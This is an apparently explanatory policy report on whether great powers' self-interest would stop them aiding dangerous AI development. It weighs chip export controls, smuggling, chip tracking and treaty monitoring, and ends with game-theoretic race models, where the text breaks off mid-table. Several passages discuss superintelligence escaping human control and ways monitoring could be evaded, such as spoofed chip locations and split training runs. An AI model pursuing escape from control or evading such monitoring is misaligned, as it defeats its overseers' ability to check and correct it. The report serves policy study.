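# Whether great powers' self-interest can prevent them from aiding dangerous AI development

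## What the claim says and what counts as aid

Building the most capable AI systems takes chips, factories, money and expertise that hardly any country can supply alone. A project in one country therefore often depends on help from another, whose government has to decide whether to allow it. Some writers on AI policy think this decision is easy for the most dangerous projects. They argue that a state that understands the danger will not help anyone create it, because the state would suffer too. In their view, this holds even if its government has no goodwill toward other countries, as long as it wants its own to survive.

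The claim matters most for the great powers, the states with enough military and economic power to shape world politics, here mainly the United States, China and Russia. If it is right, a reckless project would struggle to find a serious backer, and governments could spend less on inspectors and penalties. Otherwise, governments would have to rely mainly on those measures to prevent aid to such projects.

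A supplier is the state or company that gives or sells help, and a recipient is the state, company or group that gets it. Aid is anything that speeds the recipient's project, whether the supplier sells it, gives it away or knowingly lets it through. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The worst fear is that a superintelligence its makers cannot stop could kill people everywhere, including in a country that sold the project chips.

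### Who makes the claim

The plainest statement of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. On the book's website, under the question *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they reply that if a country seriously understood this, "there would be no incentive for them to rush ahead". Such a country would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it because it feared for its own people's lives. They point to North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies.

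That passage is about building superintelligence, with little directly about helping others build it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the point more broadly in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He writes that no state has an interest in "any actor" developing a technology that nobody can control. If he is right, this applies to projects run by a state's neighbours and customers as well as its own.

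Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, comes closest to the question of aid in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that meet international safety standards. He then imagines a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules, and asks why anyone would export chips to it. He reasons that unsafe systems from the haven could damage the exporters, and that the haven would also undercut their regulations and their competitiveness. Only the first reason depends on AI being dangerous. The other two are commercial, and a trade ministry could accept them without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

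Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make a narrower claim. Their 2025 paper, which the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises, recommends keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, calls this "incentive-compatible", meaning that each powerful state does best for itself by complying. The post compares this to nuclear security, where the United States wants Russia to know where Russia's fissile material is.

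Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, takes a similar position. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, he argues for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. Leahy and Alfour explain ControlAI's reasoning in more detail in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They hold that a country should ban superintelligence at home even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens its host government as much as anyone else.

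### How much self-interest is supposed to achieve

These writers agree that self-interest gives great powers a reason not to aid dangerous AI development, but they disagree about how much it will restrain them. It is easy to move from a modest version of the claim to a stronger one without noticing.

In the most modest version of the claim, self-interest gives a state some reason to refuse. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that the state will refuse, since it may have a stronger reason to sell. In a more demanding version, the reason to refuse is decisive once the state's leaders understand the danger. In the most ambitious version, self-interest is enough in practice, without anyone monitoring or punishing suppliers.

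Yudkowsky and Soares accept that understanding the danger is decisive, but they still want monitoring. In their view, a leader who expects to die if anyone builds dangerous AI will sincerely keep to a treaty. But some leaders may never expect this, so they write, "Monitoring is necessary. Enforcement is necessary." For them, enforcement includes military force if a country presses on regardless. They also think a coalition of frightened great powers could make even an unconvinced leader back down, out of fear of the coalition rather than of AI. The *Preamble* to the draft treaty on the book's website likewise ties the treaty's stability to the parties' ability to verify one another's compliance.

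MIRI's governance researchers, who published their own draft agreement in November 2025, are even more guarded. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a coordination problem in which nobody gains from building machines that go rogue, but AI brings real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Under the draft, any sizeable training run in a member country would need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, and the two governments would continue to use their own intelligence services to check on each other. In a later post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI warns that members might secretly collaborate with outsiders, for instance by moving research offshore to places nobody monitors. MIRI evidently does not assume that signing a treaty whose stated purpose is to prevent human extinction, or even believing what it says, would stop every government from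 helping a forbidden project.

Belfield predicts without qualification that states with strict AI rules of their own will not tolerate a compute haven. But he pairs this prediction with a registry of chips, a record of who holds each one, and random audits. He also expects some states to take part mainly because they want to keep buying chips, whatever they think of the rules. So his confidence rests on a kind of self-interest that the agreement itself would have to create.

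Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang vary the strength of the claim by recipient. They think the great powers already share an interest in keeping aid from terrorist groups and rogue states, because nobody can reliably deter terrorists, but they still want governments to track chips and stop smuggling. They treat keeping chips from another great power as a separate matter, worth considering but outside their paper's subject, and rely on threats of sabotage to deter projects of that size.

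ControlAI makes one of the more modest versions of the claim. Leahy and Alfour say that countries cannot trust one another, least of all their adversaries, to respect a ban out of goodwill. They want mutual verification and escalating consequences, such as export controls and sanctions, under agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Browne says that all governments should "in principle" be able to agree on a prohibition, and he complains that Britain's AI Security Institute can test companies' models only with the companies' consent. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an Asia Research Institute commentary on a National University of Singapore website, says that great powers want to exploit AI for their own advantage but that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe.

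None of these writers defends the version of the claim in which self-interest works without monitoring or penalties. That version is still worth testing, because governments could safely do without monitoring and penalties only if it is true.

### What a supplier can supply

Countries can buy equipment and knowledge that might one day go into a superintelligence, though nobody is offering to sell a finished one. Leahy and Alfour call these inputs "precursors", and most of them have ordinary uses. The same chips can serve a drug company, an army or a project that ends in disaster. Refusal therefore costs more than the plain claim suggests, since a supplier that withholds chips gives up real sales to avoid a harm that may never come.

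Legal drafts show how many activities could count as aid. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the book's website would prohibit parties from assisting forbidden research by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, or arranging collaboration. MIRI wants similar duties to bind companies and individuals wherever they go, so that researchers who move abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

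Of all these forms of aid, chips are the easiest to withhold. An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and a government can refuse the export licence, the official permission to sell a controlled product abroad. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods that supplier states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Nuclear goods are therefore much closer to replaceable supply, meaning aid that the recipient could get elsewhere if one supplier refused. Chips also age quickly,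 so a recipient cannot rely on a stockpile for long, and a supplier that decides to stop selling next year would still be withholding useful aid. Belfield also discusses chips that would need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working, which would let a supplier cut off aid after delivery.

This has limits. A recipient can rent computing power in someone else's data centre without possessing any chips, which is why MIRI's plan also covers remote access. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a project needs. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may originally have cost about $43,000, and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less effective if progress stopped depending on huge quantities of hardware.

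Chipmaking tools can be controlled for most of the same reasons as chips, and selling them can do more lasting harm because the buyer may learn to do without the seller. Experts are harder to hold back. MIRI notes that few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so even a handful who emigrate could make a large difference to the country that receives them. Money is easy to move. Protection is the least visible form of aid because a great power can shield another country's project from sanctions, sabotage or attack without sending it anything, for example by vetoing a UN Security Council resolution.

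Models can spread in a way that the other forms of aid cannot. A developer that openly releases a model puts its weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work, on the internet for anyone to copy. Leahy and Alfour count such releases, along with published research papers and poor security, among the ways American companies have handed strategic assets to their country's opponents. The developer does not know who the recipients are and cannot take the model back. A self-interested supplier is supposed to consider what its customer will do, but an open release has no particular customer.

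### Aiding and racing

Much of the writing on AI and national security is about racing, which means trying to finish one's own project first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same assumptions that might move the United States to race also make the race self-defeating. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

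Aiding a project is different from racing to build one. *Article I* of the book's draft treaty reflects this by giving each party a duty not to develop superintelligence and separately denying non-members the chips and factories they would need. Someone who races can hope to own the result and can at least choose the safety precautions, while a supplier leaves those choices to the recipient in return for a payment, an ally or some influence. Fear of coming second is the main motive for racing, but it usually discourages helping a rival, because the help makes the rival faster. Aid therefore looks less attractive than racing, and a state that fears its own project would probably fear someone else's more.

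On the other hand, a single shipment of chips adds only a little to a distant danger, while the profit is certain and immediate. A government that has fallen behind might also support a partner's project to keep the leader from winning outright. Evidence about whether a state will race is therefore poor evidence about whether it will aid another's project, and vice versa. An American company that trains a huge model of its own, even recklessly, is racing, which is little evidence of whether the American government would help China do the same. Some arrangements involve both racing and aid. In the joint project between the United States and its allies that Belfield also discusses, each partner would build the system and supply the others.

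### Dangerous to whom

In this report, a dangerous AI project is one that threatens serious harm to others, whether through loss of control, misuse, or the power it gives its owner. People disagree about which projects fit this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with present methods would be "global suicide". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's full report, acknowledges that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent.

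The gap is a problem for the claim that understanding the threat is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they reply that these odds are wrong. A leader who accepted the 10 percent figure would be closer to those odds than to certain death, despite having listened to the experts. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a country "understood" the threat, they therefore mean that it agrees with them.

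Treaty drafters try to avoid the disagreement by setting explicit rules. *Article II* of the book's treaty counts any activity that substantially raises the risk of superintelligence as dangerous, including early steps, and presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. MIRI's own draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, about 30 models had exceeded ten times that limit, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A government that sold chips for training another model on GPT-4's scale would be aiding a prohibited project by MIRI's standard, but would probably consider the sale ordinary trade.

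According to the Center for AI Safety summary, a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could undermine its rivals' security, while a state that loses control of it could undermine every state's. Loss of control would therefore cause shared loss, meaning harm to both the supplier and the recipient. A superintelligence that stays obedient could cause relative loss, meaning harm to the supplier because the recipient has grown stronger compared with it. Misuse can cause either kind of loss. An engineered virus might reach the supplier's own population, while a cyberattack might hit only the recipient's enemies.

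The claim in its plain form, that a supplier would suffer too, depends on shared loss. Relative loss also gives a supplier a reason to refuse, but only if it sees the recipient as a rival. An ally may welcome the recipient's new strength and want to pay for it. Even then, a state that worries only about being overtaken can sell a rival its older chips and keep the newest at home, as long as it expects to stay ahead. If the state worries about loss of control, staying ahead does not protect it, and it has to consider whether the older chips are enough for the rival to cause a disaster.

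## The argument from self-interest, premise by premise

Short statements of the claim run several assumptions together. Written out, the argument that a great power will refuse to aid a dangerous AI project needs five premises:

1. The project would harm the supplier.
2. The supplier's leaders believe that it would.
3. They weigh that later harm above the present gain from helping.
4. The state acts as one, so its ministries, provinces and companies do what the leaders decide.
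5. Refusing makes a difference to whether the harm happens.

A selfish state refuses to help if all five premises are true. If any is false, the state may still refuse, perhaps because of a law or a quarrel with the buyer, but fear of the project no longer guarantees that it will.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assesses a related argument that great powers will stop one another's superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage. Delaney splits it into three claims, assigns them probabilities of roughly 70, 60 and 60 percent, and multiplies these to get about 25 percent. By the same arithmetic, five independent premises at 80 percent each would give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance.

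The five premises above aren't independent, though, which helps the proponents. A leader who expects to die from AI will weigh the harm heavily and also police the trade ministry harder. Leaders' belief in the danger makes much of the rest of the argument more likely to hold, which is presumably why writers like Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on that belief.

### Harm to the supplier

The best argument that aid would harm the supplier comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's Center for AI Safety paper, which argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival controls it. A supplier who accepts this cannot rely on the skill of the buyer's engineers for its own safety. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence also threatens the country that builds it.

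The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a superintelligence that obeys its buyer threatens the supplier only if the buyer is a rival. Even then, a great power with nuclear weapons might expect to survive. Delaney lists this among the reasons for doubt, noting that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks and that an early superintelligence might still miss dozens of warheads. A nuclear-armed supplier could conclude that a rival's obedient superintelligence would leave it poorer and weaker but still sovereign. It would then have to fear only the other half of the dilemma, an AI that nobody controls, and most of the chips it sells will never be used to build or run one.

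MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a halt would also protect against misuse, mass unemployment and wars that AI might provoke, so a government that doubts that AI will escape human control could still support one. But some of these harms, such as unemployment in the buyer's country, would barely affect the supplier. The premise that dangerous AI would hurt its supplier is strong for an AI that nobody can stop, but for other dangers it depends on who the buyer is and where the damage occurs.

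### Belief in the danger

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument is not hard to follow, and that leaders need only pause long enough to ask the question honestly. But a leader can do so and still conclude that the chance of disaster is 5 percent, the figure at which they concede that a state might gamble. A leader who believes that figure will act on it even if it is mistaken.

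A better reply, from MIRI, is that even a small chance of extinction should be enough. Its researchers say that governments already take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and would kill millions of times fewer people than extinction would. A government that treated AI the way it treats reactors would also refuse to aid dangerous AI development at a 5 percent risk.

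There are two difficulties with this. The first is that estimates of AI risk are mostly expert judgement, whereas nuclear regulators can draw on decades of operating experience, so a minister who wants to sell can find an expert with a lower figure. The second is that the 5 or 10 percent covers all future AI from every source, while a supplier is deciding about one shipment. Suppose refusing a particular order would cut the total risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. Counting everyone alive, that would still save about 800,000 lives on average. But a self-interested state of 300 million people would count only its own citizens, which reduces the figure to 30,000, and its officials would weigh that statistical estimate against the tangible benefits of a contract.

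Leaders may also accept that superintelligence is dangerous but fail to see that a particular sale could contribute to it. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. Someone with that doubt could fear superintelligence and still see no danger in selling chips for language models. Good spying would not solve this problem, since it is much easier to find out what a foreign laboratory is doing than to predict what its work will lead to.

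Delaney still puts about a 70 percent probability on the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence, because he expects awareness to grow as AI improves. This is probably the easiest version of the danger for governments to see, since they have far more experience fearing strong rivals than fearing a friendly country's careless laboratory.

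### Later harm against present gain

If the danger is extinction, avoiding it seems clearly more important than export revenue, because no one would survive to benefit from the money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that leaders would expect their own children to die, so even a selfish politician has a stake in preventing it. The disaster may also come fairly soon. MIRI cites independent experts whose median dates for AI taking over AI research range from 2028 to 2033, when some of the people now approving exports will still be in office.

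Elected leaders nonetheless tend to have short time horizons. A minister who approves a sale can announce the jobs within weeks and enjoy the buyer's gratitude for the rest of the term, while a disaster would more likely happen under a successor. A minister who refuses the sale gets no credit in the much more common case where nothing goes wrong. Leaders without fixed terms can look further ahead, though they too may need growth this year to keep their position.

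AI projects grow gradually, which makes this worse. Delaney observes that AI development has no clear red lines, so a country can expand its computing capacity and training runs in small steps, none of which looks decisive. Suppliers face the same problem. If the government approved 50,000 chips last year and nothing happened, it will struggle to explain to an ally why 60,000 is too many. Delaney counters that a vague line can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before a member shoots it down, and Russia holds back anyway. But Russia does so because a member might shoot, whereas a supplier relying on its own judgement has no one to enforce its limit and can move it whenever a good order comes in.

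The premise is therefore about as strong as leaders' belief in the danger. Almost any leader who thought extinction was nearly certain would rightly refuse to sell. But when the risk is 5 percent, spread over a decade and many shipments, ordinary political pressures are enough to lead them to sell.

### Whether a state acts as one

Even if a head of government decides against a sale, the chips can still arrive. The best reason to think they won't is that there are few companies to watch. Belfield thinks a chip registry could begin with reports from six: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Delaney treats the United States and China as single decision-makers for simplicity. He calls this somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. He does expect the US government to take more control, though, if China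 starts sabotaging American projects.

The US government has itself been divided over AI chip exports, which makes it hard to identify a single American position in autumn 2026. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that President Trump later lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, while members of both parties were demanding tighter controls on the company's exports. By December 2026, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three stricter bills to the annual defence package.

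Critics of *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from ControlAI, think China is less of a single actor than it looks from outside. The plan would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years. It relies on national regulators, free of political interference, to license models above a certain size and shut down projects that break the rules. The critics ask what would happen if Beijing signed such a treaty and intended to comply.

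They expect problems at every level below the national leadership. Officials and companies would pressure the regulator, which might let one under-reported training run pass and then accept a rigged test. Provincial officials build their careers on growth and investment, so if a local laboratory became the pride of the region, they would help it delay inspections and filter what the regulator saw. The laboratory might train several pieces of a model on grey-market chips, each piece small enough to escape the licensing rules, and join them after passing its audit. A Chinese laboratory would then be well on the way to a forbidden system without anyone in the national leadership having chosen it.

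The critics cite China's effort to clean up its air between 2013 and 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling pollution monitors. They did this even though smog harms everyone, including the officials who disabled the monitors. Their behavior changed when the central government bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams, so a determined leadership can make a state act as one, though it takes effort. The critics therefore recommend borrowing from China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies. They also think the United States may currently be the bigger obstacle to a deal.

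These scenarios are invented, and an official who tolerates smog might well refuse to risk extinction. They also concern laboratories evading a ban at home, but the same gaps could let aid reach foreigners. A poorer province such as Guizhou, which has built up cloud-computing centres, could rent capacity through a middleman to a foreign laboratory that Beijing would never have approved, and its officials would count the contract as investment.

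Smugglers already exploit such gaps. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

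A government can also look away on purpose so that it can later deny having helped. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because deniability protects a government from blame and sanctions but not from a runaway AI. Leaders who fear the project therefore gain nothing by aiding it in secret. Deniable aid appeals to leaders who don't share that fear, or to a ministry that wants to hide its dealings from its own president.

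### Whether refusing makes a difference

Refusing to supply the newest chips ought to have a large effect. The companies that matter in Belfield's account are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could keep a buyer from getting these chips.

This reasoning fails when another seller is ready to supply the buyer. A supplier that refuses then loses the contract, and little changes except who gets paid. Each seller can make this excuse about the others, and developers make it too. MIRI notes that Elon Musk has justified joining the race to superintelligence by arguing that it would happen without him. MIRI also estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates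 that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. These estimates concern developers, but a supplier that refuses alone has the same problem.

Refusing to sell can help because the buyer's next-best supplier usually delivers later or delivers something worse, and a delay is valuable if somebody uses the time. A refusal can also lead other suppliers to refuse. Neither effect helps much if the alternative is nearly as good and its seller is keen.

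Some opponents of export controls suggest that refusing to sell makes matters worse. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* reports that when the US Senate voted in October 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, opponents argued that heavy-handed controls would alienate partners and drive them to rivals. They wanted the United States to export its whole range of AI technology so that foreign buyers would not turn to China's. Their case was largely commercial, but a frightened government could adapt it. It could argue that customers who need next year's chips may listen to its safety concerns, and that they would have no reason to listen if it refused to sell to them.

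This reverses the self-interest argument, because the fear that was supposed to stop the sale becomes a reason to make it. But a supplier has this influence only while the buyer needs the next shipment and believes the supplier might withhold it. A government that has come to depend on the revenue will find it hard to withhold shipments. Belfield describes hardware that would give a seller firmer control. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would stop a buyer from linking them into a cluster big enough for the largest training runs, or they could build chips that begin such a run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. With a working veto of that kind, selling to keep influence could be a sensible policy. But the technology still needs development, and without it the seller is relying mostly on the buyer's goodwill.

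### A request from an ally

The premises interact, as an invented case illustrates. A great power is the only maker of the best AI chips, and a mid-sized ally asks to buy 100,000 of them for its national laboratory. MIRI puts the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip, at about $500,000. At that price, the order is worth around $3 billion.

The laboratory is ambitious and careless. It employs few safety staff, lets no outsider test its models and stores them where a competent criminal gang could steal them. The great power's intelligence service thinks there is a 5 percent chance that within ten years the laboratory will build something it cannot stop, and admits this is a guess. The foreign minister wants to approve the sale because the lease on a naval base in the ally's territory runs out next year. The trade minister wants the revenue. The president faces an election in eighteen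 months.

Most of the premises hold here. A runaway AI would hurt the great power along with everyone else, and its leaders accept that this could happen. The export office can block the sale, and blocking it would matter because nobody else makes comparable chips. But the argument also assumes that the danger will outweigh the benefits in the leaders' decision, and that premise fails. The benefits of approving the sale would come at known times, mostly before the election, while the danger is an uncertain estimate for the next decade. The president probably approves the order and asks the ally to promise better safeguards.

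If the buyer is a rival but the case is otherwise the same, the president refuses the sale. No naval base is at stake, and the chips would strengthen an opponent even if the laboratory never had an accident. The 5 percent risk hardly affects the decision, since ordinary rivalry is reason enough to refuse. But while the ally would have bought its chips openly, the rival tries to buy them through shell companies. The state then fails to act as one, because the chipmaker's sales staff have a $3 billion reason not to look too closely at a new customer in a third country.

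In the example of the ally, every premise holds if the whole government knows that the laboratory will use these chips to build an AI that kills everyone. The trade minister wants to live, the naval base is worthless if everyone dies, and the chipmaker's managers have families to protect. This is the world Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and they are right that self-interest prevents aid in it. But the condition is demanding, because the chipmaker's managers and the officials who check the paperwork must share the president's certainty, and all of them must be sure that this particular order will lead to the disaster.

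Finally, in the case of the doubtful 5 percent, suppose a second great power offers similar chips six months later, with no questions asked. Refusing now would lose the contract and perhaps the base, delay the laboratory by half a year, and leave it with a supplier that doesn't care about safety. The premise that refusing makes a difference then fails. A sincerely worried president might even sell because of the worry, on condition that inspectors can visit the laboratory. That condition is prudent if the president would withhold the next shipment when the laboratory turns the inspectors away, and otherwise it is an excuse.

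If the danger is certain and a second seller is waiting, refusing to sell will not save anyone on its own. The president would also have to persuade or threaten the other seller, or sabotage the laboratory. If the second seller is equally certain of the danger, it will withdraw its offer without any pressure. Self-interest alone can therefore prevent the sale only when every capable seller believes the danger is certain.

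### Backing self-interest with rules

Proponents mainly reply that self-interest doesn't have to be enough on its own, because governments can write rules that make the weak premises more likely to hold. Their proposals differ, but each still relies partly on goodwill.

Chip tracking mainly helps a state act as a single actor. Under the Center for AI Safety paper's plan, anyone selling high-end AI chips abroad would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would be used between visits. Officials would also verify that old chips were scrapped, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

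The chips could also report where they are. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that several such servers could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to achieve perfect security.

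American lawmakers have taken up parts of this. Eastland reports that one of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes another measure, a whistleblower scheme that would pay people who report illegal exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. This would give a chipmaker's employees a financial reason to side with the state over their employer.

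In the invented case, tracking would help the president who refused the rival and then lost chips to smugglers. It would do nothing about the sale to the ally, because that sale had a licence and tracking doesn't limit what a government can approve. Tracking also shows where a chip is, but not what it is being used for. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that China may guard its AI chips like fissile material if the United States does so first. They compare this with the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. Their hope is reasonable, but it depends on Beijing deciding that it has the same problem.

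Belfield's proposed pact among chip suppliers, the Secure Chips Agreement, would address the problem that a refused buyer can turn to another seller. An international AI agency would help judge which buyers met its safety standards. If every capable supplier joined, a buyer refused by one member could not get chips from another supplier, so refusing would make a difference again. The agreement would also have given the president in the invented case a better answer than yes or no, because the ally could have had its chips once it had repaired its safeguards. Belfield adds a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for missing chips, so a distributor could no longer ignore a vanished shipment.

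The agreement works only while its members keep refusing good customers. Belfield foresees resentment from big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they lack effective AI regulation of their own. Some members will want to make an exception for a friend, and once one does, the others will again lose contracts without keeping chips from the buyer. Today's export controls hold together partly for reasons that have little to do with AI catastrophe. Belfield attributes the allies' participation to worry about China's capabilities and to alliance politics, and those motives would weaken if the careless laboratory belonged to an ally. He also thinks China is unlikely to join the agency whose standards the agreement would enforce. In 2024 he wrote that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years, if not decades, away, but China's absence would matter more as its own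 chips improved.

A treaty with monitoring and penalties mainly changes how leaders weigh the decision to help, because the penalties would arrive within their term of office even if the danger did not. A president who puts the risk at 5 percent may still be quite sure that sanctions would come before the election. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so the chips the ally ordered would go into buildings that inspectors could enter. Governments that helped a secret project would face sanctions and visa bans, and members could disrupt the project if pressure failed.

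Scher and Thiergart want governments to check one another's compliance "rather than relying on goodwill", and they argue that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They admit that most of their methods need years of research, and that cheating will become harder to detect if developers learn to spread one large training run over many small data centres. They also assume that key leaders are committed to cooperating. Monitoring can show such leaders whether others are complying, but it can't create that commitment.

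Punishing the most powerful members is harder still. MIRI would have the United States and China run the treaty together, so if one of them supplied an ally's forbidden project, only the other would be strong enough to impose a serious penalty. Delaney puts only about a 60 percent chance on China sabotaging American AI enough to delay it by six months, even if China expected to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, partly because China would fear escalation. A shipment of chips to an ally is a much weaker provocation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger a voluntary halt, and that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force.

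Governments have to believe to some degree that the danger is real before they will accept inspectors and turn away business, and none of these rules creates that belief. MIRI says that the political will for its agreement does not exist yet. The Asia Research Institute commentary is more hopeful, arguing that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring rivals together, as it did over the ozone layer, infectious disease, nuclear proliferation and climate change. But climate change is an awkward example for suppliers, because many governments that signed climate agreements and say they believe in the harm still sell coal, oil and gas to anyone who will pay.

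## What game-theoretic models predict

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a model, each outcome has a numerical payoff for each player, and a combination of choices is stable if no player would do better by changing only its own. The argument from self-interest requires leaders to fear the danger enough to refuse aid, and a model can be used to calculate how much fear that takes. Most published models describe states racing to build AI, with no outside supplier. They are still relevant to aid, because the outcome of a race depends on how far ahead the leading state is, and aid changes that.

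### When a selfish state would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) tries to show that a purely selfish state could prefer to stop developing superintelligence. Opponents of a ban often argue instead that each state would keep building whatever the others did, since stopping alone would let a rival win. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

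In one model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. A state that pauses moves more slowly but takes every precaution, so its AI is safe if it wins. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys. AI researchers' median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of them see at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in a broader sense, such as permanent loss of control.

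A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states receive −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled AI. The self-interest argument depends on this shared loss. At C = 1, losing control is as bad for each state as winning safely is good.

The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on the uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

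P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard with probability Q = 1 − P. With no gap, each wins half the time. A small σ makes even a slight lead nearly decisive, while a large σ leaves more to luck. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

Comparing the payoffs gives the cost of catastrophe above which the leader pauses:

- If the laggard also pauses: C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1
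- Even if the laggard races: C > (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

The laggard's thresholds are the same as the leader's, but with P in place of Q. Since P is larger than Q, the laggard must be more afraid than the leader before it will pause.

Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so both outcomes are stable.
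- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.
- **Preemption:** both states race, even if both would have preferred a mutual pause.

For a worked example, take W = 1 and σ = 0.2, so that B = 0.75.

| | No gap | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | 50% | 73% |
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | C above 0.76 | any C |
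| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | C above 2.16 | C above 0.70 |
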